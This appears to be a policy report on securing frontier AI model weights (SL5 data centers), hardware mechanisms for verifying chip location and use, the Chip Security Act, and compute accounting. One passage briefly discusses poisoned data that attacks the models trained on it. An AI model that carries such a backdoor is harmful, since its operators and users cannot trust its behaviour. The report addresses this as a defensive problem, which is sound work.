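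The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A channel that carries answers out therefore can't carry an attacker's commands in. Engineers keep the critical components as simple as possible and prove mathematically that they behave as specified. AI has recently made this sort of work much faster, so it may be reasonable to leave some of the proofs until later.

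RAND says builders could start today with proven technology, and recommends detailed designs and prototypes. It accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for most uses, and recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's summary of the design gives no price, processing speed or construction time, so planners can't yet compare it with an ordinary data center on any of these.

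A proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the US government and run with private companies, would cost tens of billions of dollars. This figure doesn't separate the cost of security from the ordinary cost of a large data center. The proposal is to begin with small, inference-only sites, which could test the technology, train staff and provide emergency protection for models that turn out, after training, to need it.

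### Building in, retrofitting or moving

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $50bn to $60bn, including about $35bn for Nvidia's equipment. A total of $55bn would leave about $20bn for the building, power, cooling and everything else. The security costs that follow are hypothetical, because nobody seems to have published real ones.

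Suppose that SL5 construction adds a tenth to the $20bn, or $2bn, if it is included from the start, and that adding it later costs $6bn and closes the site for six months. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, the site loses $8bn of value a year, so the closure wastes $4bn and the retrofit costs $10bn in all.

The developer could instead spend $0.5bn preparing the site for a later upgrade by buying a larger plot, strengthening the floors to carry shielded racks, and leaving routes for protected cables and separate power lines. Finishing the job later would then cost $2.5bn and close the site for only three months, for a total of $4.5bn. The table shows the expected cost of each plan at different probabilities that the site will need SL5.

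| Chance that the site needs SL5 | Ordinary site, retrofit if needed | Leave room, finish if needed | Build in everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5bn | $0.7bn | $2.0bn |
| 20% | $2.0bn | $1.4bn | $2.0bn |
| 50% | $5.0bn | $2.8bn | $2.0bn |

Leaving room is better than doing nothing if the chance is above about 9 percent, and building in everything is cheapest if it is above one in three. These figures assume the installed chips are good enough. If they aren't, a retrofit could also mean buying $35bn of new chips, less whatever the old ones are worth for other work.

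The table also leaves out the risk of theft during the delay. If an ordinary site has a 5 percent chance each year of losing weights whose theft would do $20bn of harm, each unprotected year adds $1bn to the expected harm. SL5 wouldn't prevent every theft, but if it prevented half of this expected harm, it would recover its $2bn cost in four years, not counting any slowdown in research.

A developer that already has a large ordinary site could retrofit it for $10bn, or open a separate secure site one-twentieth the size for about $3bn, including security. The smaller site could also do useful work from its first day. But it couldn't handle a training run that needs the large site's full gigawatt, so new models would still be exposed during training. A small secure site is a sensible first purchase for this developer, but if a large site is still being planned, the cheapest protection is to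 leave room in it for later security upgrades.

### The main objections

Critics of strict security worry most that it would slow research. Under the draft, researchers can't write and test code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because each program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Thiergart herself says that the extreme separation of information common in secret US programs would reduce productivity at AI companies too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to the desert to be near a data center.

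The draft answers some of this by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network and secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. IFP adds that developing the ability to reach SL5 doesn't in itself slow anyone down. That is mostly true of preparation, but the switch to SL5 would certainly slow some work, and it would stop a company from selling direct online access to its protected models. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to earn more by using such models for internal research than by serving customers with them. If that expectation is wrong, a company might keep postponing the switch because it can't afford to lose the revenue.

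Others doubt that the protection will ever be worth having, since rivals can get similar abilities in other ways. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Weight security doesn't prevent distillation. However, a developer can block a customer it suspects of distillation, but not a thief who has the weights. Thiergart replies that if China caught up, each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's models, and the same security measures protect against sabotage.

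A determined state might get in anyway. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaking into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. This is evidence that the threat is real, but also that expensive government security can fail. It strengthens the case for measures that still work once an attacker is inside, such as the limit on outgoing data.

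The restriction on training across several sites may be the most serious technical problem. Developers increasingly want to combine data centers in different places because no single place has enough power. In ordinary training, chips share their results every few seconds. The draft would require large transfers between enclaves to go on encrypted disks, which can carry a huge amount of data but take hours to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of training might need to share results only once a day, though they admit this is speculative. A developer that plans to train across five sites should find out whether this works before building them, since SL5 might prevent the sites from training a model together.

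Vetting people and screening data for hidden attacks are two more problems with no good solution yet. Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how they monitor staff. The draft suggests that companies may need government help, perhaps including new laws. It also recommends screening all outside data for hidden attacks on the models that read it, but acknowledges that the best detectors fail against skilled attackers. For now, it relies on holding new data in a separate area, on human reviewers, and on more research. It also recommends recording which detector checked which data, so staff can repeat the check with a better one. If a model has already trained on poisoned data, though, cleaning the data won't repair the model.

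These gaps are a reason to start on the laws and the research, which are slow. Shielding needn't wait until the gaps are closed, because it blocks radio signals whether or not the vetting works.

A planner should be more cautious about the draft's details. It doesn't yet specify how strong the rack shielding must be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. At a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), speakers presented the SL5 work alongside a separate RAND standard for SL3 and another framework from a US government center. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most common existing standards were not designed for AI training. A company that builds exactly to version 0.1 may not meet the requirements of version 2, which is another reason to leave room.

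### Cheap steps that keep the option open

Of the inexpensive steps, the most urgent is to tell chip makers which security features the company will want and write those features into purchase contracts while the designs can still change. Several buyers asking for the same features would have more influence than one. Architects of new buildings can plan for the space, floor strength and cable routes described above, and keep power and cooling separate from other tenants'.

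A company can also store its weights in fewer places. It has to protect each extra copy now, then find and delete it before switching to SL5. It can set generous limits on outgoing data at first and tighten them as engineers learn how much traffic the work needs. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated.

Volunteers could work in an isolated office for a few months to find out which tools are missing while mistakes still do little harm. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* proposes experimenting with a new office for employees who like working from home. Meanwhile, the company can start screening people for the most sensitive jobs and recording where its equipment came from. None of these steps commits the company to SL5, and most would also help against ordinary criminals.

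### Signs that a site can no longer be upgraded

No published test shows when a data center can no longer be modified to meet the draft's requirements, but the requirements imply several warning signs. The clearest is that the owner can't create a continuous barrier around the weights, because other tenants occupy part of the building or there is no space for shielding between the racks and the walls. Remote sites can fail the guard requirements, since the rules for some kinds of storage require someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

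Business reasons can also make a site impossible to upgrade. Contractors will never get the access they need if customers' contracts rule out closing the site for several months, if the company has nowhere else to run its models, or if each training run depends on the site's fast links to other sites.

Old chips are a less certain sign, because the company will replace them within a few years anyway. The deciding factor is whether the next order of chips has the necessary features. If that order is already final and lacks them, the site will probably have to wait another full generation, and the company should plan its secure site elsewhere.

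## Building checks into AI chips and data centers

The next order of chips may also determine whether outsiders can ever check what a data center does. If two countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size until they know how to do it safely, each will want evidence that the other is complying, because a country that complies alone could fall behind. Some of that evidence could come from hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or beside an AI chip that let others check or limit how the chip is used. Many of these need years of engineering, and companies keep selling chips without them in the meantime. Other checks need no new hardware, so delaying them is much less of a problem.

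### What a verifier needs to know

A verifier could be an international inspectorate, a rival government or an export agency. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), it has to confirm that an operator's chips did the work the operator declared, that the resulting models obey the rules, and that the operator left nothing out of its declaration, whether at a known data center or a hidden one.

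A treaty might regulate something other than size, for example by requiring safety tests before release. The verifier would then need to know that the company released the same model that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, November 2024) suggests running the test in a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a state.

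Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. The supply chain for advanced chips is fairly easy to monitor because it is narrow, while a hidden data center may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a verifier who looked only for very large buildings could miss the run.

### Finding the chips

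Inspectors can visit a data center, count its chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. They can look for a random sample of serial numbers instead of examining every chip. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspections could begin immediately, but only where the host lets the inspectors in, and a count does not show what the chips are computing.

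A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely. It sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key (a secret number stored inside it) and sends back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds.

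A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. The verifier therefore needs servers close to the places where chips are allowed to be. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said such tracking would show roughly which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Washington research center, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to identify the building it is in.

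The private key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracts it can use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer location checks meant for a chip that is actually in Shanghai.

### Checking what the chips do

To help verify what chips are being used for, Scher and Thiergart suggest making some uses impractical by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, meaning the amount of data that can pass between them each second. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. This would hinder ordinary training, in which chips send one another corrections to the weights that take up about as much space as the weights themselves. Chips that run a finished model could still work because they only need to send out the model's answers.

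If the slow link carried one megabyte a second, which is ample for text, sending corrections for a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, and a training run that needed 10,000 exchanges would take more than 600 years. But if someone cheating found a way to train while sending a thousandth as much data over the link, the run would take less than eight months. The verifier would have to set the limit with such methods in mind and tighten it as the methods improve. The limit needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code.

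A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and trusted computers analyze the copy to see whether it fits the work the operator declared. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, can also help. A verifier can use power readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare the estimate with the operator's ledger of chip use. The readings are much less useful for identifying the kind of work, since a state could disguise it.

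A design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would place a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A sealed case could protect both and destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open it.

Functions inside the AI chip could give a verifier the most information. The chip could be designed to start only if its basic software is unaltered, and then to keep traces of everything it runs for confidential analysis. Some versions of these features are already common because they also protect against hackers. But a verifier must either trust the chip's maker or confirm that the finished chip matches its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

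| Method | What it can show | Can owners use it with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | How many chips a site holds | Yes |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Often, by adding software |
| Bandwidth limit | That a group of chips isn't part of a larger training run | Yes, with small changes to the network |
| Network tap | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared work | Yes, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
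| Secure processor | Whether a chip's memory fits the declared work | Probably, once someone has built and tested it |
| Functions inside the chip | In most detail, what the chip ran | Only if the chip has the necessary circuits |

People can also reveal violations. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary spying as further kinds of check. These need relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

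### How long the slow parts take

Scher and Thiergart list several mechanisms whose development has to start early, including secure processors, data centers that both sides trust, systems for tracking existing chips and the supply chain, chips that can only run finished models, and protection of model weights against theft. They estimate a lead time of one to three years for secure processors added to existing hardware, and two to five years for new chips, including the time to replace the existing stock. They thought one version of the secure processor could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. These are expert estimates from November 2024 and are not based on a completed project.

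If a treaty needs working checks by January 2030, the latest date to start work on secure processors is between January 2027 and January 2029, depending on how long the work is estimated to take. For new chips, the latest date is between January 2025 and January 2028, so under the slower estimate the work is already almost two years late. These dates leave no safety margin.

The two-year estimate for new chips looks optimistic. If a chip takes two or three years to go from early design to delivery, and the stock of chips takes another two years to turn over, the total is four or five years. Two years would be realistic only if the necessary circuits were already in a chip that is about to ship.

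Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, give reasons to lean toward the longer estimates, although they don't estimate the time in years themselves. They agree that owners could add network taps and sensors to existing chips, but someone must first design the devices, build trusted computers to analyze the data, and develop the analysis. They expect that cheaters will probably be able to get around the checks in and beside chips until research makes substantial progress. One to three years may therefore be enough to produce a working device, but experts would still need time to attack it, and its makers would need time to fix the faults.

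Location checks have progressed faster than this. Two years after the estimates, Nvidia has location software covering more than 100,000 chips. The software came quickly because it runs on ordinary chips and doesn't need tamper-proof hardware. It may be good enough for catching smugglers, but a treaty between rival states would need checks that are much harder to fool. AI may also speed up the design of new hardware, though factories will still need time to make it.

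This work also needs funding before a treaty exists. Baker and colleagues suggest support from government research agencies and philanthropists, along with pilot programs at companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the US government takes over advanced AI development, it should run a separate verification project in parallel.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

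The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose the whole stock grows at this rate, nobody retires a chip, and from a certain date every new chip has some safety feature. After t months, the share of computing power without the feature is:

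Share = 2^(−t/9)

After 24 months, the old chips' share falls to about 16 percent because so many new chips are added. The 24 months begin when the feature ships, so a delay postpones the whole decline. In the table, one unit is all the computing power in use in January 2028.

| Date the feature ships | Computing power without it | Share of the total in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 1 unit | 16% |
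| October 2028 | 2 units | 31% |
| July 2029 | 4 units | 63% |

Each delay of nine months doubles the amount of computing power without the feature, and also doubles its share on any later date.

The share of chips with the feature matters most for rules about the largest and newest AI systems. Developers train these systems mainly on recent chips, so once nearly all recent chips have the feature, an agreement can require developers to use it. A small number of old chips without it makes little difference.

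For a verifier worried about a secret project, the amount of unmonitored computing power matters more than its share of the world's total, because the project needs a certain amount however much everyone else has. If the project could gather 2 percent of an unmonitored stock equivalent to a million of today's chips, it would have the equivalent of 20,000. If the feature shipped 18 months later, the same 2 percent would be equivalent to 80,000. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so an old stock that is too small to be dangerous now may be large enough later.

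Planning a retrofit requires counting chips, because technicians would have to visit every chip that lacks the feature. Epoch AI's estimate is for computing power, which grows both because companies buy more chips and because each new chip is faster. If the two contributed equally, the number of chips would double only every 18 months. Two years after the feature shipped, the chips without it would provide 16 percent of the computing power but make up 40 percent of all chips.

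Retiring old chips helps only slowly, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are young. If every chip lasts exactly five years, only about 5 percent of the computing power without the feature is gone two years after the feature ships, and about 39 percent after four years. If chips last three years, 36 percent is gone after two years and all of it after three. Chips retired from one data center may also keep running elsewhere. A company sells its old chips when newer ones do the work more cheaply, and a buyer who can't get newer ones has good reason to keep using them.

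All these figures depend on continued growth. If sales stopped growing on the day the feature shipped, old chips would still provide about 35 percent of the computing power two years later.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The United States has so far cared about chip location mainly because of smuggling. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

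In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool judges the chips' location from data reported by the servers and from signal delays. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

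Delay does little harm when chip owners cooperate, because they can install the reporting software on chips they already have. Smugglers won't install it, but it can still help catch them if Nvidia knows which chips should be reporting and someone visits the owners of those that aren't. If chips changed hands before anyone kept track, their owners may be impossible to find.

Congress may soon require some kind of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. According to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count.

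The bill would require only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so it would spread existing checks without obliging anyone to develop better ones. It would apply to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, which seems to exempt chips already abroad for as long as they stay with their owners. If exports grow at the rate Epoch AI gives for all sales, the exempt computing power could grow 2.5-fold during the year the bill allows. That matters less if the chosen mechanism is software that owners can add later.

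By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banking Committee chairman Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed. The text was still unpublished, so its deadlines and exemptions may differ from those in the March version. The defense bill would also include two other bills, one to stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and one to restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

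### Can the checks be trusted?

Chip companies have argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) cites an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. These prototypes and Nvidia's own tool are good evidence that approximate tracking is feasible, but they are not evidence that it can withstand a determined attack.

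Tampering is a serious problem because owners can spend years attacking a chip in their own building, but how serious depends on the attacker. Suppose each chip has its own key, extracting a key takes $50,000 of laboratory work, and a smuggler makes $20,000 on each chip. The smuggler would lose money on every key, so the check deters him even though a skilled laboratory can defeat it. A state that wanted 10,000 hidden chips for a military project might be willing to pay $500m. Sealed cases and repeated testing by experts who try to break the protections can make attacks more expensive, and a verifier can combine several independent checks so that a cheat has to defeat them all.

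Location checks raise little privacy concern because they can reveal only the general area a chip is in. Network taps are far more intrusive because the data passing between chips can include a company's model and its customers' information. The usual proposal is for both sides to inspect the tap beforehand and to analyze its data in a secure place that releases only the verdict. Baker and colleagues would also limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most companies and universities. But spies could try to steal model weights through a tap, so a badly secured one could do more harm than good.

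Governments might use the same hardware to shut down a rival's computers or punish a company at home. Nvidia has called proposals for built-in tracking or disabling features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company was responding both to these proposals and to Chinese regulators, who had summoned its executives over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips. Its objection is strong against a remote off switch but much weaker against a chip that only answers a location check. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a mechanism can limit what a chip does as well as report it, several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

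A rushed design could also put the same permanent flaw into millions of chips. As with encryption algorithms, it is safer to keep the checks in a replaceable part, such as a separate processor, at least until experts have spent a few years trying to break the design. Meanwhile, chip makers could provide the connections and space that such a processor needs.

### Lost sales

Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to an American company or government. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that a tracking law would drive them to other suppliers, leaving the United States with less influence over AI hardware and fewer chips to track. Shao (2026) argues in a law-journal note that the Chip Security Act could miss its security aims and harm the US chip industry, and recommends changes to the bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported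 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government had protested against the whole package.

The loss in China would be limited, because Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still sold $2.4bn of less advanced chips in its latest quarter. The greater risk is in places like Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Nvidia has decided to impose its own tool on foreign neoclouds, which suggests that it expects most of them to stay. But it made that decision under political pressure, and customers will have more choice if Chinese chips improve.

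Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could also let American companies sell more, by replacing some export bans. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries partly because it can't tell what individual buyers will do with the chips. Location software alone wouldn't bring the extra sales, and checks on use are further from ready.

### Inspection as a substitute

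Inspection could make much of this hardware less urgent. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to data centers can often replace advanced technology, and that countries could verify many agreements soon if they had the political will. A planner who expects inspectors to have wide access can therefore treat a delay in location checks, in particular, as less serious, because inspectors can count chips of any age.

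Inspection has weaknesses that more money alone won't remove. Governments have to agree to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings, and negotiating that could take as long as designing a chip. Inspectors also have to keep returning, so the cost is ongoing and rises with the number of sites. Rehman objects that the March bill may not require its "periodic" inspections to be unannounced, and advance notice would give an operator time to move illegal chips in or out. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at running chips whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need bandwidth limits, taps or the operator's records.

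Even a simple count of chips requires a list to compare it with. A chip maker can now record at little cost which buyer received each serial number, and can require buyers to report resales. If it starts only after the chips have been resold several times, inspectors may be able to count every chip in a building and still not know how many are unaccounted for worldwide.

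## Keeping accounts of computing power

Inspectors need compute accounting as well as a list of chips. Compute accounting means recording how much compute an organization used, on which chips and for what purpose, so that others can check it.

Organizations keep two different accounts of computing power. A developer adds up the compute that went into a single model, because several laws impose extra duties on models above a certain total. A data center records chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) to show that its unexplained capacity is too small for a forbidden training run. Both accounts depend on day-to-day records that are easy to keep but nobody can recreate afterwards.

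### A ledger for a data center

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the ledger method, in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips do, outsiders check the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data center has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example in which an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At the achieved speed, one chip-hour is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run would reach the limit after about 5.6 million chip-hours. The invented ledger below covers 30 days.

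| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Answering customers | 4,000,000 |
| Declared training runs, all permitted | 1,800,000 |
| Tests and experiments | 500,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 600,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 300,000 |

If the remainder is the same every month, a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost 19 months, which a verifier might accept. But the time needed for a violation depends on the limit, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found that the four treaty proposals with outright limits on training set them anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the lowest limit, the same remainder would allow a violation in less than two months.

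It also depends on how much the verifier trusts the entries. If nobody can confirm that the idle chips were idle, the remainder rises to 900,000 chip-hours and the secret run takes just over six months. If the operator also trains with less precise numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast, the run takes about three months. An operator might also record training as serving customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest catching this by re-running some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust, though they say such a facility would be hard to set up. Devices attached to the chips could provide a further check.

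Finally, the verifier needs accounts from more than one data center. Twenty data centers like this one would have six million unexplained chip-hours a month in total, enough for the forbidden run in about four weeks if they could train a model together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore recommends that governments register every cluster above a certain speed or amount of memory, which would let the verifier add up the unexplained chip-hours across clusters.

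### What belongs in a model's total

A developer can estimate the compute behind a model in two ways. The Commission's first formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

The total computation of a run is C = N × L × H × U, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the fraction of that speed it achieves. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at half their top speed, C is about 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

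The second formula, which works for many language models, is C ≈ 6 × P × D. P is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens gives C ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends that developers report the figures from both formulas, since a large gap between them may reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

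The formulas don't specify which activities to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles, which the table compares with the rules the Commission adopted in July 2025.

| Principle | The Commission's rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system | Count what adds to the model's abilities, but not failed experiments, repeated calculations that save memory, or a teacher model's training |
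| 2. Leave out free, openly available resources | Leave out public machine-made data, but count the training behind existing weights that the developer builds in |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Leave out safety tests, but count any training that changes the model |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Allow an error of 30 percent |
| 5. Require an itemized report that others can audit | Require a total and a description of the method |
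| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Set a threshold for compute only |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | Update the threshold "when necessary" |

The principles are mostly meant to stop developers from making a project look smaller than it is. Separate cost and compute thresholds help because a developer can substitute one kind of spending for the other, for example by replacing human-written data, which is expensive but uses no compute, with model-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot. The exemption for open resources would not cover anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise, it could publish a half-finished model and then leave out the compute used to make it.

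The third principle is instead meant to avoid penalizing developers for safety work. It is easy to abuse, since a company can describe ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that auditors can check.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI companies, published its own advice in 2024. Casper and colleagues agree that developers should be free to leave out open resources and to use estimates. Their main complaint is that the advice lets developers ignore the teacher, the model that supplies the answers in distillation.

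### Leaving out the teacher

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large teacher model that it never sells. It then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data with the teacher, and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller student model on that data. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What the company counts | Student's total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
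| Also the teacher's data, as the Commission requires | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues recommend | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The total changes almost tenfold although the student model is the same. A real example is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Casper and colleagues point out that its widely quoted budget of $6m leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose answers helped to train V3.

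Regulators have twice considered closing this loophole and decided against it. The Commission's draft counted teacher models, but its final rules leave them out. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5m in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Lawmakers later removed that clause and a condition based on the cost of training, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

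There is a good reason to leave out the teacher's training compute. If the company distilled ten tiny models for use on phones, counting the teacher's compute each time would put all ten above the threshold, however weak they were. The Commission's rules may cover some students anyway, because they treat whatever a developer makes from a large pretraining run as the same model, but it is unclear whether that includes a student with pretraining of its own. If developers report the teacher's training compute on a separate line, regulators can decide later whether to count it, and can treat a student that rivals its teacher differently from one that runs on a phone.

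### Why late records are worth less

An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't measure afterwards how much computing they did. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days at half their top speed performed 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. At 35 percent of top speed, they would have performed 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below it. If nobody recorded the speed, an inspector who knows the number of chips and days still can't tell whether the total crossed the threshold. Examining the saved model doesn't solve the problem, because the inspector can count its parameters but can't tell from it how many tokens it was trained on.

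Gaps do even more damage to a data center's ledger. If the operator loses one month's records, all 7.2 million of that month's chip-hours are unaccounted for, which is more than the forbidden run needs. Perfect records from then on would not reduce that number. Treaty members could agree to ignore everything before the treaty's starting date, but they would then have to accept that one of them might already have a secret model.

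The Commission has already had to make allowances for missing records of training data. Developers need not retrain models released before August 2025 if the information is no longer available, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

The other reason not to wait is that companies settle into their own ways of counting compute. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model. The Commission lets developers choose their own method, and as of October 2026 it had not asked Europe's standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One company might count the compute used to generate synthetic data as research, while another counts it as training. Each would then build its software, budgets and cloud contracts around its own categories. Once a regulator picked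 one method, both could comply from then on, but their earlier totals would still not be comparable.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for what this would cost, but it should be much less than replacing chips or rebuilding a data center. Company staff could sort the entries again in a few weeks, perhaps with AI doing most of the work, but only if the companies had kept the original entries and not just the totals.

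### What nuclear accounting has shown

Governments have decades of experience with a similar problem. Nuclear plants keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium. The opening stock plus everything that arrives, minus everything that leaves, should equal the stock on hand. Any gap corresponds to the unexplained remainder in a chip-hour ledger.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to judge whether the government had declared all its highly enriched uranium, most of which it had made years earlier with no inspectors present. Their first calculations did not balance. They then compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium that remained. In September 1993 the agency reported that the declared amount was consistent with what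 the plant could have produced. It could reach that conclusion partly because the operators had kept records that they never expected to show to anyone.

The United States had much more trouble accounting for its past production. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the Department of Energy calculated that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 1994. After subtracting known uses and losses, the books showed 2.8 tonnes more than the department could find. The department blamed poor measurements, material stuck in equipment, badly measured waste and clerical errors. Records alone can't rule out theft, though the gap isn't evidence of it. The missing amount is only 2.5 percent of the total, but it would be enough for about 350 bombs, based on the IAEA's figure of roughly 8 kilograms per bomb.

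The comparison with nuclear material supports keeping compute records early, with one reservation. Inspectors can still weigh and test whatever uranium and plutonium is left, but computation leaves almost no evidence except an electricity bill, so they have to rely more on records. The reservation is that these records lose much of their value as better models appear. Plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years, while a secret model trained in 2026 may be unremarkable by 2030, so a company need not keep every detail forever.

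### Thresholds that aged quickly

The best argument against settling compute accounting early comes from legal thresholds. Lawmakers chose them when a model's abilities depended mainly on pretraining, and that changed within a couple of years.

| Rule | Threshold for training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
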